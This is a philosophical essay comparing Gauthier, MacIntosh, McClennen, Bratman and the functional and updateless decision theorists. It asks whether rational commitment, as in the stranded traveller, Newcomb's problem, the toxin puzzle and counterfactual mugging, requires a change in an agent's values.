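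Franssen raises the more serious objection that the calculation works only for one agent joining a population of people who follow fixed rules and do not choose their dispositions rationally. The formula treats *r* as given, but if everyone is choosing a disposition at once, *r* depends on what they choose. When *r* is close to 0, the threshold is so high that nobody has reason to go first. Straightforward maximisers could therefore stay as they are, even though they would all gain if they all changed. Morris and Ripstein suggest a partial answer. They read Gauthier as explaining why an ability that ordinary people already have is rational, and most people acquire it by growing up among cooperators. This answer does not try to show how cooperation could start among rational people who lack the ability.

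The argument also depends on others being able to detect a person's character to some extent. Koons (1994) summarises Gauthier's central claim as the view that a person is more likely to be taken for a constrained maximiser if she is one. Someone who could hide her character completely would gain from making agreements but not from keeping them.

### From having the disposition to acting on it

The formula shows when an agent benefits from *having* the disposition. Gauthier also needs to show that *acting* on it is rational, because a disposition can be beneficial to have but irrational to act on. Parfit, for example, thinks it can be rational to make oneself irrational.

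Gauthier applies the test of maximisation to dispositions instead of to single choices. He counts a disposition as rational if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other, and a choice as rational if it expresses a rational disposition. Vorobej, borrowing from Parfit, called the second claim the Inheritance Principle. MacIntosh reconstructs one of Gauthier's arguments for it as follows: nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational, and intending to retaliate is rational because it prevents attacks, so retaliating must be rational too.

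MacIntosh objects that this argument seems to treat a claim as true because its truth would be useful. Anyone sure that retaliation is irrational can also reverse the argument and conclude that nobody can rationally intend it. But he sees a possible defence, which is that usefulness may be part of what makes an action rational, even though it does not make a claim true.

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) develops a defence of this kind with a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Each would do better if they brought in both harvests together. The farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, and he is indifferent to his neighbour. The neighbour can tell whether the farmer is sincere, and will help first only if the farmer sincerely assures him that he will help in return.

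The farmer would do best to give a sincere assurance and then break it. He could do both, but he cannot plan to, because being sincere includes intending to keep his word. The best plan he *can* choose is to give the assurance and keep it. He also cannot give most weight to this plan now and to the cost of helping when his neighbour's crops are ready. If he knows he will weigh things that way later, he cannot give a sincere assurance now.

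Gauthier then imagines an objector, who he thinks might be Parfit, who agrees that the farmer should convince himself that helping in return is rational but says this belief would be false. Gauthier thinks the objection relies on a bad analogy between action and belief. A belief can be useful but false, because its truth doesn't depend on whether it helps the believer. The objector assumes that actions have a similar standard, namely whether they make the agent's life go as well as possible from then on. Gauthier sees no reason to accept this assumption. He thinks reasons for acting come from the agent's aim, so a way of deliberating is rational if using it serves that aim. Its benefits include the actions it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance, as well as the actions it leads to.

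Gauthier admits that the objector's position is consistent. He complains that it makes a rational person outwit her own rationality to get what she wants, and that we shouldn't accept such an account if a better one is available. That is a reasonable basis for preferring one theory to another, but it won't persuade someone who thinks the truth about what we have reason to do might sometimes be inconvenient.

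### Choosing against one's preferences

MacIntosh denies that anyone can rationally choose against her present preferences, and he uses Vorobej's argument about deterrence against the constrained maximiser. Once the other player has cooperated, she has reason to drop her disposition. If she could not drop it, other people could rely on her, but MacIntosh says the disposition would only cause her to cooperate and would not give her a reason to. He adds that Gauthier's principle would impossibly require her to adopt a disposition that she can never revoke, and later to revoke it.

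MacIntosh cites Gauthier's 1988–89 paper, *In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor*, as an explicit defence of the view that people can rationally act on a disposition in this way. In a letter that MacIntosh reports, Gauthier also answered the objection that the agent would switch. He argued that an agent who was going to switch never had the most advantageous way of deliberating, because other people would know that her commitments were empty. On his view, the disposition worth having is one that she would not reconsider after it had served its purpose.

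MacIntosh agrees with that, but he doubts that anyone could have such a disposition while keeping her old aims. She still judges dispositions by those aims, and once the other player has cooperated, defecting serves them better. He thinks her latest judgment should count, because rational people respond to changes in their situation. Gauthier could reply that nothing unexpected has happened, since the agent knew when she made the commitment that she would later be tempted to break it.

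MacIntosh replies that her information may be the same, but the effects of having the disposition are different. Beforehand it could win the other player's cooperation, and now it can only leave her worse off. This is correct, but it does not settle the dispute. Maximising from the earlier point of view favours keeping the disposition and maximising from the later one favours dropping it, so the principle of maximisation cannot by itself determine which point of view she should take. MacIntosh also needs the claim that reasons must come from what the agent wants *at the time of acting*, which Gauthier denies.

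### Resolute choice and stable plans

The philosopher Edward McClennen reached a similar position by studying how people carry out plans over time. His *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) distinguishes three kinds of chooser. A myopic traveller plans to promise the fare and then not pay, without noticing that the driver will know the promise is false. A sophisticated traveller predicts that he would not pay, rules out every plan that depends on his paying, and either stays in the desert or looks for something like a bond. A resolute traveller behaves like the traveller with the new rule, and pays because that was his plan.

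McClennen's resolute chooser gives up separability, the principle that an agent at any point in a plan should act as if it were starting afresh from that point. A man who found himself in the city with 1,000 in his account and no history would have no reason to hand the money to a passing driver. The resolute traveller thinks his history makes a difference. He also avoids the expense of binding himself. If arranging a bond cost 50, the sophisticated traveller would end up with 998,950 and the resolute one with 999,000.

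Gauthier makes a similar point about the toxin puzzle. A donor will pay someone a million dollars at midnight if she intends at that moment to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day. If the donor counted being strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin, as an intention, it would be worth her while to do that. Gauthier concludes that it must be rational for her to make up her mind and drink it, since that gets her the same money without the unpleasant night. His opponents will agree that making up her mind would be less unpleasant, if she could do it, but they deny that this gives her any reason to drink the toxin in the morning, when she already has the money.

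Resolute choice requires the traveller to take his earlier plan into account when deciding what to do now, but it does not require him to want different things. He could also be said to have acquired a preference for carrying out his plans, but then every decision rule that took account of the past would count as a preference, and saying that his values had changed would no longer mean much.

The Stanford philosopher Michael Bratman also thinks that plans have a force of their own, but he doesn't draw Gauthier's conclusion. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he writes that plans settle practical questions, raise further questions about means, and rule out options that don't fit. He gives the example of someone who expects to be short of time in an evening interview and decides in advance how to answer certain questions. During the interview, she follows the plan and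 fills in the details. Her earlier and later intentions refer to each other and fit together, much like the intentions of two people working together.

McClennen describes the resolute agent as striking a fair bargain among the selves it has at different times. Bratman thinks this takes the comparison with two people too far. The earlier self will be gone when the later one acts, so it cannot respond if the later self breaks the bargain. A driver who had already left the city would be in much the same position.

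For Bratman, plans matter most in Sartre's story of a young man who has to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. Neither value outweighs the other. If he decides to stay and then changes his mind, he acts on something he cares about each time, but he governs his life over time less well than if he had kept to his decision. Sticking to the plan would settle a choice that his values had left open, without changing what he values.

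The traveller's values do not leave his choice open, because in the city they favour keeping the money. Bratman holds that a rational planner must suppose that it will be rationally permissible to carry out each part of the plan when the time comes. This is close to MacIntosh's premise that rational agents can intend only what they expect to find rational. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) describes Bratman's "No-Regret" condition as his explanation of why intentions should be stable. Under this condition, the agent considers how she will later look back on having kept to her plan or abandoned it. A diner who has decided to stop at one glass of wine will be glad the next morning that she did. The traveller will not regret having kept the fare, unless he cares about the driver, and the toxin drinker will not regret having skipped the toxin. Gauthier and Bratman therefore disagree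 about whether she should drink it.

Bratman counts an agent's general policies about how much weight to give different considerations among its plans, and adopting such a policy comes closer to a change of values. Suppose the traveller adopted a policy of giving great weight to debts of gratitude. This would affect his deliberations much as a concern for rescuers would, and he might find it hard to tell which he had. He could check by asking whether he would be glad to learn that somebody else had paid the driver. If so, he probably cares about the driver and is not only following a policy.

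### Promises and failed threats

In papers from the 1980s, Gauthier defended carrying out threats as well as promises. He argued that if forming the intention had been the best choice, acting on it was rational, provided the agent still thought she had judged the odds correctly. This is close to the updateless choice that some later decision theorists recommend. Gauthier withdrew his defence of deterrence in *Assure and Threaten*.

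Gauthier's new account begins from the idea that some actions, such as giving a sincere assurance, are possible only for someone who intends to do something later. He first considers the rule that people should always do what fits with such earlier actions. But this would bind someone who foolishly promised to meet a friend no matter what, forgetting that he needed the time to prepare for an important interview. Gauthier then considers exempting every commitment that was a mistake. That would release a buyer who offered $100 for something and then realised that the seller would have accepted $50. Nobody would deal with a buyer who paid only when his offer turned out to be the lowest the seller would have accepted.

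So Gauthier says the agent should keep the commitment if doing so leaves her at least as well off as she would have been had she never made one. Otherwise, the commitment has proved foolish, and she should do whatever is best for her now. The buyer should pay the $100, as long as the object is worth that much to him. The table applies this test to three earlier cases, assuming that the driver and the donor always read intentions correctly and that the enemy is certain to attack a defender who would not retaliate.

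| Agent | With no commitment | Keeping it | Breaking it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller in the city | 0 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 | Pay |
| Toxin drinker in the morning | No money | A million and a day's illness | A million | Drink |
| Defender after an attack | 50 harms | 100 harms | 50 harms | Not retaliate |

The defender cannot use the 1984 argument that his intention cut the expected harm from 50 to 1, because he now knows that the intention failed. Gauthier thinks this is why threats and assurances differ. An assurance has usually worked by the time someone has to keep it, because the other person has already helped, whereas a threat that has to be carried out has failed. Gauthier's everyday example is a farmer who threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane if his neighbour stops doing his part. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves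 both with a ruined lane, and the farmer would have been better off maintaining it alone from the start. Since he can foresee this, he cannot sincerely make the threat.

The test also rules out some useful promises. Gauthier describes a farmer who gets 5 if his neighbour doesn't help him. If they help each other, he has a 0.8 chance of getting 8 and a 0.2 chance of getting 0. Promising to help in return is worth 6.4 to him on average, so he would like to make the promise. But in the unlucky case, keeping it would leave him with 0 when he could have had 5, so he would not keep it and cannot sincerely make it. He could promise to help only if he is lucky, but that would be worth 8 to his neighbour, who gets 9 by working alone. An unconditional promise would be worth 10 to the neighbour.

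Gauthier's solution is to apply the test to policies instead of single commitments. If the farmer has a policy of making such promises and has gained from it in other years, he may still be better off keeping this one than if he had never had the policy. Similarly, a company may have reason to retaliate against a competitor's price cuts, even at a loss, because its policy of retaliating has paid for itself. This makes many threats rational again, but not those Gauthier calls apocalyptic. No earlier gains could make up for total disaster, so a rational agent could not sincerely threaten it, however unlikely the threat was to fail.

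Parfit (2001) questions whether past gains should count at all. He imagines someone who has become disposed to ignore threats and would otherwise have died some time ago. Another person now threatens to blow him up unless he hands over a coconut. The disposition has made his life go better overall, so on Gauthier's account he should keep the coconut and die. Parfit grants that such a view has some appeal for promises. Someone who has gained from being trusted may feel that he owes something in return. But it is hard to see what the man with the coconut owes anyone, or why he should act on a disposition that will now get him killed just because it once saved his life.

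MacIntosh makes the opposite objection, that the 1994 account forbids too much. A defender who cannot threaten accepts a certain attack to avoid a small chance of something worse. Gauthier holds that a way of deliberating is rational if it makes the agent's life go best, and by that standard making the threat seems better. MacIntosh suggests that, when choosing its intentions, Gauthier's revised agent has in effect switched from maximising expected utility to avoiding the worst possible outcome.

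MacIntosh also doubts that keeping a promise is so different from carrying out a threat. In both cases the agent passes up something it would prefer at that moment. The promiser can console herself that she is still better off than if she had never promised, but he thinks what the two agents give up differs only in degree. If this consolation makes it rational to keep a promise, Gauthier has to explain why a comparison with never having promised, which she can no longer choose, should matter to her now. MacIntosh concedes that intuitions about the two accounts conflict, and he rests his case on the claim that the 1994 account contradicts itself when an agent can arrange to acquire new desires. He also thinks the 1994 account still doesn't ensure that keeping a promise is rational, because once the neighbour has helped, an intention not to help him back passes Gauthier's test more easily than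 the original intention did.

MacIntosh treats promises and threats alike, because in both cases the agent has come to want to do what it said it would do. Gauthier had concluded that no account of reasons could make an agent's choices look best from every point in its life. MacIntosh claims that his account does this, but he can say so only because the defender judges what is best by a different standard after the attack.

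## The view that a better decision theory needs no change at all

MacIntosh and Gauthier agree that the stranded traveller has to change something in himself before a perceptive driver will take him. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an agent with the right decision theory can get the lift without changing itself. Once in the city, it works out that paying is the best choice, and pays. It needs no bond, earlier promise or new desire. They write that such agents "can simply adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly".

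If a better decision theory needs no self-modification, agents who follow it never have to ask whether a commitment has changed their values, because they have changed nothing. Some critics reply that the theory has included unusual values all along, and that its defenders mistake those values for a way of deciding.

### Newcomb's problem

The theories are easiest to tell apart in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

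An agent who follows causal decision theory reasons that nothing it does now can affect what is in the boxes, so taking both must leave it $1,000 better off. The predictor usually foresees this, so the agent leaves with an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, while agents who take one box average $990,000. Agents who follow evidential decision theory, the other standard rule, choose the act they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen, so they take only the opaque box.

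Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, also leads the agent to take one box, but for a different reason. The agent thinks of its choice as the output of a mathematical function, the procedure that turns its beliefs and goals into a decision. The predictor has an accurate model of that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, although neither affects the other. So when the agent imagines its procedure producing "one box", it also imagines the model producing "one box" and the opaque box being full. They call this relation subjunctive dependence.

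All three theories fit a single formula,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) × U(*o*),

where P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) is the probability that outcome *o* would follow if the agent, having observed *x*, did *a*. The theories fill in that probability differently and share the same utility function. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, who wrote that "decision theories should not be seen as offering competing theories of value".

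Functional decision theory has found more support online than in philosophy departments. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defended it in *The Journal of Philosophy*. But William MacAskill begins *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* by observing that many people in the online "rationality community" take the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not.

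### Paying without having promised

By the time the traveller has to pay, he can see that the driver has already rescued him. Causal and evidential agents hold that observation fixed in every alternative they consider, so they see paying as a loss of $1,000. A functional agent uses the observation only to identify the situation its decision procedure is responding to, which is being rescued and asked for the fare. If the procedure's output in that situation were "refuse", the driver would probably have foreseen it and driven on. So even at the cash machine, the agent compares the expected value of being a payer, 989,010, with that of being a refuser, 10,000.

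Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, makes this feature central. An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in, and then follows it. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of their theory in which the agent chooses whole policies, and the two theories imply the same choices in the cases relevant here.

McClennen's resolute traveller also pays, but because he made a plan in the desert. Suppose instead that the driver found him unconscious, judged his character from a diary in his bag, and mentioned the fare only when they arrived. The resolute traveller would then have no plan to carry out. An updateless traveller would still pay, because he follows the policy that would have served him best, even if he had never considered it before.

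A functional agent will also stick to a policy that has failed. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer whose program will publish her victim's secret, costing him $1,000,000, unless he sends her $1,000. Publication would hurt her too, so she runs the program and sends him a letter only if she predicts that he will pay. A causal agent would pay, which makes him a good target. A functional agent refuses, even after he gets the letter. If her predictions are always right, he never gets one. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse, refusers lose 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average and payers lose $1,000, so refusing is still the better policy. Yudkowsky and Soares say a functional agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but they misplaced a decimal point. At that rate refusing costs only $110 on average, and the break-even rate is 0.1%.

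An unlucky refuser loses $1,000,000 when he could have lost $1,000. He is much worse off than if he had never been disposed to refuse, so by Gauthier's 1994 test, applied to this one commitment, he should give in. The functional agent accepts such losses because its policy does better overall.

### What a causal agent would turn itself into

A causal agent that thinks about the matter early enough can see the advantage of being someone who pays. Changing itself is an action like any other, and in the desert that action would cause the driver to stop. So causal decision theory recommends that its followers stop using it, at least for problems they have yet to meet. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who defends causal decision theory, calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit before the prediction to taking one box should do so. He describes this as turning the agent's future self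 into an automaton that carries out the plan without deciding anything.

The causal agent wants to change only where somebody will respond to what it is likely to do. Suppose smokers often die of cancer, but only because a lesion in the arteries causes both the cancer and a love of smoking. A causal agent who enjoyed smoking would refuse to bind itself never to smoke, because the promise would not remove the lesion. But it would bind itself at once to take one box if the predictor had not yet made her prediction.

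A causal agent that rewrites itself does not end up following functional decision theory. If a predictor studied the agent on Monday and it rewrote itself on Tuesday, the rewriting could not affect what she had put in the box. The agent would therefore design its successor to take one box when the prediction is based on its character after Tuesday, and both boxes otherwise. Online writers call this successor "Son of CDT". Some causal decision theorists accept that rational agents may be inconsistent over time in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares think the correct theory should endorse its own use. They believe a functional agent would not want to change itself in any "fair" problem, meaning one where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem.

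The causal agent could give its successor either the rule "take one box" or a preference for taking one box that outweighs $1,000. The predictor would fill the box in either case, so the dispute between Gauthier and MacIntosh comes up again for the successor, and causal decision theory does not settle it.

Dai has also described a situation in which a causal agent would not want to become updateless. Suppose that nine people in ten are updateless and one in ten is causal, that nobody can tell which is which, and that random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The updateless players cooperate and expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 each, whereas they would get 1 each if they all defected. A causal player defects and expects 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, so it would do worse by becoming updateless. Dai thinks this removes a major argument for his own theory. The advantage of being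 updateless, like that of being one of Gauthier's constrained maximisers, depends on other people being able to recognise which kind of agent they are dealing with.

### The counterfactual mugging

A traveller who pays the driver has received a lift, but in the counterfactual mugging the agent pays and gets nothing. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for 100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent 10,000, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. She explains all this to the agent and shows it that the coin has landed tails.

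Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying is worth −100. The predictor does not have to be very good for the policy to be worthwhile. If she is right with probability *p*, someone who would pay can expect 5,000*p* − 50 and someone who would refuse can expect 5,000(1 − *p*), so paying is the better policy once *p* is above 0.505.

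A causal agent has good reason to bind or modify itself if it hears about the game before the predictor has tossed the coin or formed her prediction, but it has no reason to pay if it first hears about the game after seeing tails. An updateless agent pays in both cases without ever having made a commitment, even though the predictor is the only one in its world who will gain from the payment.

In the discussion of Dai's online essay *Where do selfish values come from?*, one reader replaces the coin with the question of whether the quadrillionth digit of pi is odd or even. Someone who does not know the digit has the same reason as before to want to be a payer. But the case is even stranger, because the digits of pi are the same in every possible world, so if she loses, she could not have won in any of them.

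### Copying a selfish agent

Suppose that a machine is about to copy a selfish agent, so that there will be two people, A and B, with the same memories and character. A will then be able to give up 1 so that B gains 10. The agent thinks he is equally likely to find himself as either of them. Beforehand, then, a policy of giving is worth

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 10 = 4.5

to him. Once he finds that he is A, giving is worth −1. In the discussion of his essay, Dai gives a similar example, in which one copy chooses between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 for the other copy. He concludes that an egoist would want to modify himself before the copying.

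This example requires no prediction, and B actually exists and receives the 10. The agent already knew that there would be an A and a B, and what each choice would mean for them, so the only thing A has learned is "I am A". This reverses his preference because his values are indexical, meaning they refer to his own position. If U(*w*, *i*) is the value of world *w* to the person in position *i*, the agent first ranks worlds by ½U(*w*, A) + ½U(*w*, B), and afterwards A ranks them by U(*w*, A) alone.

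An updateless agent's utility function does not include *i*. Dai points out that the agent can still favour one copy over another, as long as the weight it gives each copy stays the same whichever copy it turns out to be. He thinks that indexical values are unstable in any agent that can modify itself, because such an agent will foresee the reversal and remove them.

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers three ways to design a selfish agent. The first gives the agent a utility function over its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning machine. This agent refuses to pay the mugger and would want to change itself if it foresaw the game. The second starts with an agent that cares about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing. It also refuses to pay, because once it sees tails, it no longer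 cares about whoever would have seen heads. The third would be stable, because it would contain a fixed, detailed description of one individual and would always favour him. Dai notes that humans are not born with such a description, so their selfishness needs another explanation.

If ordinary selfishness involves an agent's concern narrowing as it learns, then the person who refuses to pay has changed values, while the updateless agent has kept the values it started with.

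An agent of this kind could stop the process by freezing its values. If it did so just before the copying, the frozen values would cover A and B equally, and A would give up his 1. If A froze his values after waking, they would favour A permanently. Dai thinks a human might instead decide that the narrowing had been a mistake and return to earlier values. Returning to the values held before the first observation would remove selfishness altogether. Dai does not say which option we should choose.

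### Whether the theories differ in values

One online critic concludes from such cases that functional and causal agents mainly differ in their preferences. On this view, functional agents act as if they valued all their copies equally, while causal agents value only the copy they find themselves to be. The debate over which of them is rational would then be largely about words. Dai agrees that this helps explain why updateless advice seems odd to many people. But he denies that the issue is merely verbal, because selfish causal agents would give up both their decision theory and their indexical values as soon as they could modify themselves.

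A defender of functional decision theory rejected the critic's claim completely. He said an agent's values come from its utility function, not its decision theory, and cited the prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin as evidence. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, the twins reason identically in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. An agent who follows functional decision theory concludes that she and her twin will make the same choice, so she cooperates to get her own million, without considering her twin's money.

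A causal agent who cared about her twin's money as much as her own would cooperate too. Her cooperation raises their combined payoff from $1,001,000 to $2,000,000 if the twin cooperates, and from $2,000 to $1,001,000 if the twin defects. To tell the two agents apart, suppose that a guard has locked the twin's lever on "cooperate" and would never have locked the agent's own. The caring agent still cooperates, but the functional agent defects, takes $1,001,000 and leaves her twin with nothing. So the functional agent was not cooperating out of concern for her twin, and the defender is right about this case.

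The result changes if the guard tossed a coin to decide whose lever to lock. A policy of cooperating when free to choose is then worth $1,000,000 to each twin, and a policy of defecting is worth 0.5 × 1,001,000 = $500,500. An updateless agent who finds her lever free will therefore cooperate, even though she knows she could take the extra $1,000 at no risk. The critic's description looks more plausible here because she behaves like someone who cares about her twin.

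The critic accepted that the twin case favours his opponent. He had in mind cases where one copy makes itself worse off for the sake of others, such as MacAskill's example of the bomb. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs him $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases has put a bomb in the left-hand box if she expected him to take the right-hand one, and has otherwise left it empty. The agent can see a bomb on the left. A functional agent takes the left-hand box anyway, because that policy would save him $100 in almost every possible case, although in the actual one he burns to death. He would take the right-hand box only if he thought that dying was more than a trillion trillion times as bad as losing $100.

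In some versions of the counterfactual mugging, paying can benefit someone real. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, an agent who sees tails has an even chance of being the simulation, in which case paying will earn the real agent 10,000. A causal agent would then pay, for an expected gain of 4,950, if it would care about the real agent's money even as a simulation. Here a difference in values is enough to explain why one agent pays and another doesn't. Without a simulation, the only people who benefit are in worlds that the agent knows are not real, and in the version with the digit of pi those worlds are not even possible. The critic's description still predicts what the agent will do, but it attributes a very strange concern to an agent that may say it only wants money.

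The calculation is consistent with both views. After seeing tails, the updateless agent still gives heads a weight of 0.5, although it no longer believes there is any chance of heads. Dai's opponents can read that number as a measure of how much the agent cares about the world where the coin landed heads. His supporters can read it as the agent's earlier probability for heads, which its decision rule requires it to keep using.

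Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), considers the choice between rules and values from a designer's point of view. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, and he thinks some of the theory's advice is "insane". In his view, someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, just once, should of course pay. A person known to refuse would probably not have been threatened, but Schwarz considers this irrelevant once the threat has been made. He admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. People who pay do better once they face the threat, while people who refuse do better if we also count the threats they never receive.

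Schwarz would get the benefits of functional decision theory by giving an agent that follows causal decision theory different values. If a prisoner minds her clone's sentence as much as her own, she has no reason to confess. In his version of the dilemma, both get one year if they stay silent and five if they confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other serves ten. Her silence reduces their total from ten years to two if the clone is silent, and makes no difference to it if the clone confesses. Likewise, a man too proud to give in to blackmail will deter blackmailers as effectively as any agent that follows functional decision theory. Schwarz's agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems almost never arise in a world like ours.

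Schwarz also disputes the claim that the theories differ only in how they assess what would happen. When a functional agent evaluates refusing the blackmailer, it mostly considers worlds where no threat arrives and it never gets to refuse, which is hard to describe as working out the consequences of refusing. The agent also has to suppose that a mathematical function gives a different answer from the one it actually gives, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to reason from such suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as the main drawback of their theory.

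In Schwarz's oddest example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he values existing even when miserable. So if he follows the theory, he has children and a miserable life, even though he already exists and his choice cannot change that. A reader objected that the cases in which followers of the theory do badly are impossible if the predictions are perfect. Schwarz replied that he had meant very reliable but fallible predictions, which allow an agent to face a case where its policy leaves it worse off.

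### Caring only about the actual world

A person can reject updateless reasoning without being selfish. In an exchange with Dai, another critic said that he cares only about the real world, and that paying the mugger would mean acting as if he cared about a world that does not exist. As far as he could tell, the usual justification for paying is that an agent's choices at different times should be consistent, and he saw no independent reason to accept that requirement.

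Dai found this puzzling. If there is only one real world, the agent's later self knows more about which one it is, so Dai didn't see why the earlier self would want to overrule it. It would make sense if the two selves had different values, for example if the agent at first cared about many worlds and later only about those it might still be in. But Dai thought this would be a peculiar way to be altruistic. The critic answered that what the later self knows gives it different incentives. At the cash machine the agent would be better off not paying, while in the desert he was better off if the driver predicted that he would pay. The critic thought it would be confusing to call this a difference in values.

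The critic seems right about the traveller, who at both times prefers a free lift to a paid one and a paid one to none. The critic's answer also works for the mugging. Someone who stakes 100 to win 10,000 on heads has made a good bet. If the coin lands tails, he would still prefer to keep his 100, but nobody would say that the coin had changed his values. The earlier self wants to control the later self's choice because the predictor responds to that choice, and it doesn't have to think that it knows better than the later self.

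The copying example is not a problem for this critic, since someone who is not selfish can be glad that B gets 10. It is a harder case for an egoist who wants to give the same answer. The egoist knew all along what A and B stood to gain and lose, yet he reverses his ranking of the two outcomes when he wakes up as A. He can say that he has always valued the same thing, "what happens to me", but that phrase covered both copies before and covers only one now, so it is fair to say that he no longer wants the same outcomes.

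In his online series *Decision theory and metaphysics*, Elias Schmied tries to make the updateless recommendations easier to accept by starting with what he calls "commitment theory", which says that people should commit once, as early as possible, to acting however they would have wanted to commit themselves to act. They would then behave much as functional agents do, without having to claim that it is rational to pay the mugger after seeing tails. Schmied describes the commitment as a psychological change, a new sense of what it means to act correctly, which makes these people resemble the traveller with the new rule. He thinks the full updateless view also needs metaphysical claims, which he argues are true.

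Dai is reluctant to give up the word "rational" so early. He would prefer a theory on which agents can always do what is rational, without forcing their future selves to be irrational. He no longer fully endorses updateless decision theory, which has many unsolved problems. But if his future self does follow something like it, he expects that to be because his future self thinks it is right, not because of an earlier commitment.

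## The view that the question has no deeper answer

MacIntosh, Gauthier and the defenders of functional decision theory assume that there is a fact about whether the stranded traveller's values change. But if "he now cares about paying rescuers" and "he still wants the money but follows a new rule" predict the same conduct, perhaps they describe the same man, much as 0°C and 32°F describe the same temperature. One of Dai's critics made a similar point about causal and updateless agents. The idea has a respectable basis in the way many decision theorists define utility.

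### Utilities as summaries of choices

Many decision theorists derive an agent's utility function from his preferences, rather than treating it as a measure of how much he wants things that explains what he does. They start with his preferences between options and require only that these be consistent. For example, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A representation theorem then shows that if the preferences meet all the requirements, and there are enough options, some set of probabilities and utilities will always give the preferred option the higher expected utility. The probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities except for their zero point and unit, which are as arbitrary as those of a thermometer.

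Preferences can yield numbers if we give death in the desert a utility of 0 and a free ride a utility of 1. We then offer the traveller a choice between a ride he pays for and a gamble that gives him a free ride with probability *p* and otherwise leaves him to die. If he is indifferent when *p* is 0.999, the paid ride has a utility of 0.999. Multiplying all three utilities by 1,000,000 produces the figures 0, 999,000 and 1,000,000, which represent the same preferences.

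The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* says that many decision theorists think an agent's utilities are only a summary of his choices. If they are right, it makes little sense to ask whether the traveller with the new rule "really" prefers to keep the money he hands over. He chooses to pay, so his utility function must rank paying higher, and MacIntosh's claim that he has new values means only that he pays. Gauthier could fit the same facts by keeping the utilities unchanged and attributing the difference to the rule.

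The drawback of this view is that utilities can no longer justify anything. The post points out that someone who has to defend a preference will naturally cite how much she values each outcome and how likely she thinks it is. That defence is circular if her values are only a summary of the preferences she is defending. MacIntosh and Gauthier are arguing about what gives an agent *reason* to pay, so both need utilities to be more than a summary.

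### Redescribing the outcomes

The traveller with the new rule still haggles over hotel bills and picks up coins in the street, so no utility function for money alone fits everything he does. The person who drinks the toxin is an even clearer case. Drinking cannot affect whether she gets the money, as Kavka notes in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), and on every other day she avoids being ill. If the only outcomes are "ill" and "well", her preferences are inconsistent.

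The agent's preferences become consistent if the description of each outcome includes whether she was paid to intend to be nauseated. She prefers being nauseated to being well if she was paid to intend it, and prefers being well on ordinary days. These preferences don't contradict each other, so she now counts as a maximiser with slightly unusual tastes.

The same method works for any agent who does one definite thing in each situation. We assign a utility of 1 to whatever he would do there and 0 to everything else. He then maximises his utility whatever he does, even if he keeps some promises and breaks others. So our being able to describe a committed agent as having new values is no evidence that he has them.

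*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) reconstructs John Broome's argument about this problem from *Weighing Goods* (1991). Some redescriptions of outcomes seem reasonable. In an example of Amartya Sen's, a dinner guest would take a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple. Offered the two apples, she takes the small one, because her host will get the other. Her choices seem circular until we notice that taking the big apple and leaving the host the small one is a different outcome from taking it and leaving an orange.

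Broome's own example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he doesn't want to look like a coward. Maurice can say that staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is one outcome, and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering is another. His ranking, from best to worst, is then

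home (instead of Rome), Rome, mountaineering, home (instead of mountaineering).

Broome worries that if Maurice may draw any distinction he likes, nobody can have inconsistent preferences, and the requirement of consistency becomes empty. He suggests two ways to prevent this. We could count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in such a way. Both solutions rule out some preferences as irrational in themselves. Broome concludes that followers of Hume, who think that any consistent preferences are acceptable, cannot adopt either.

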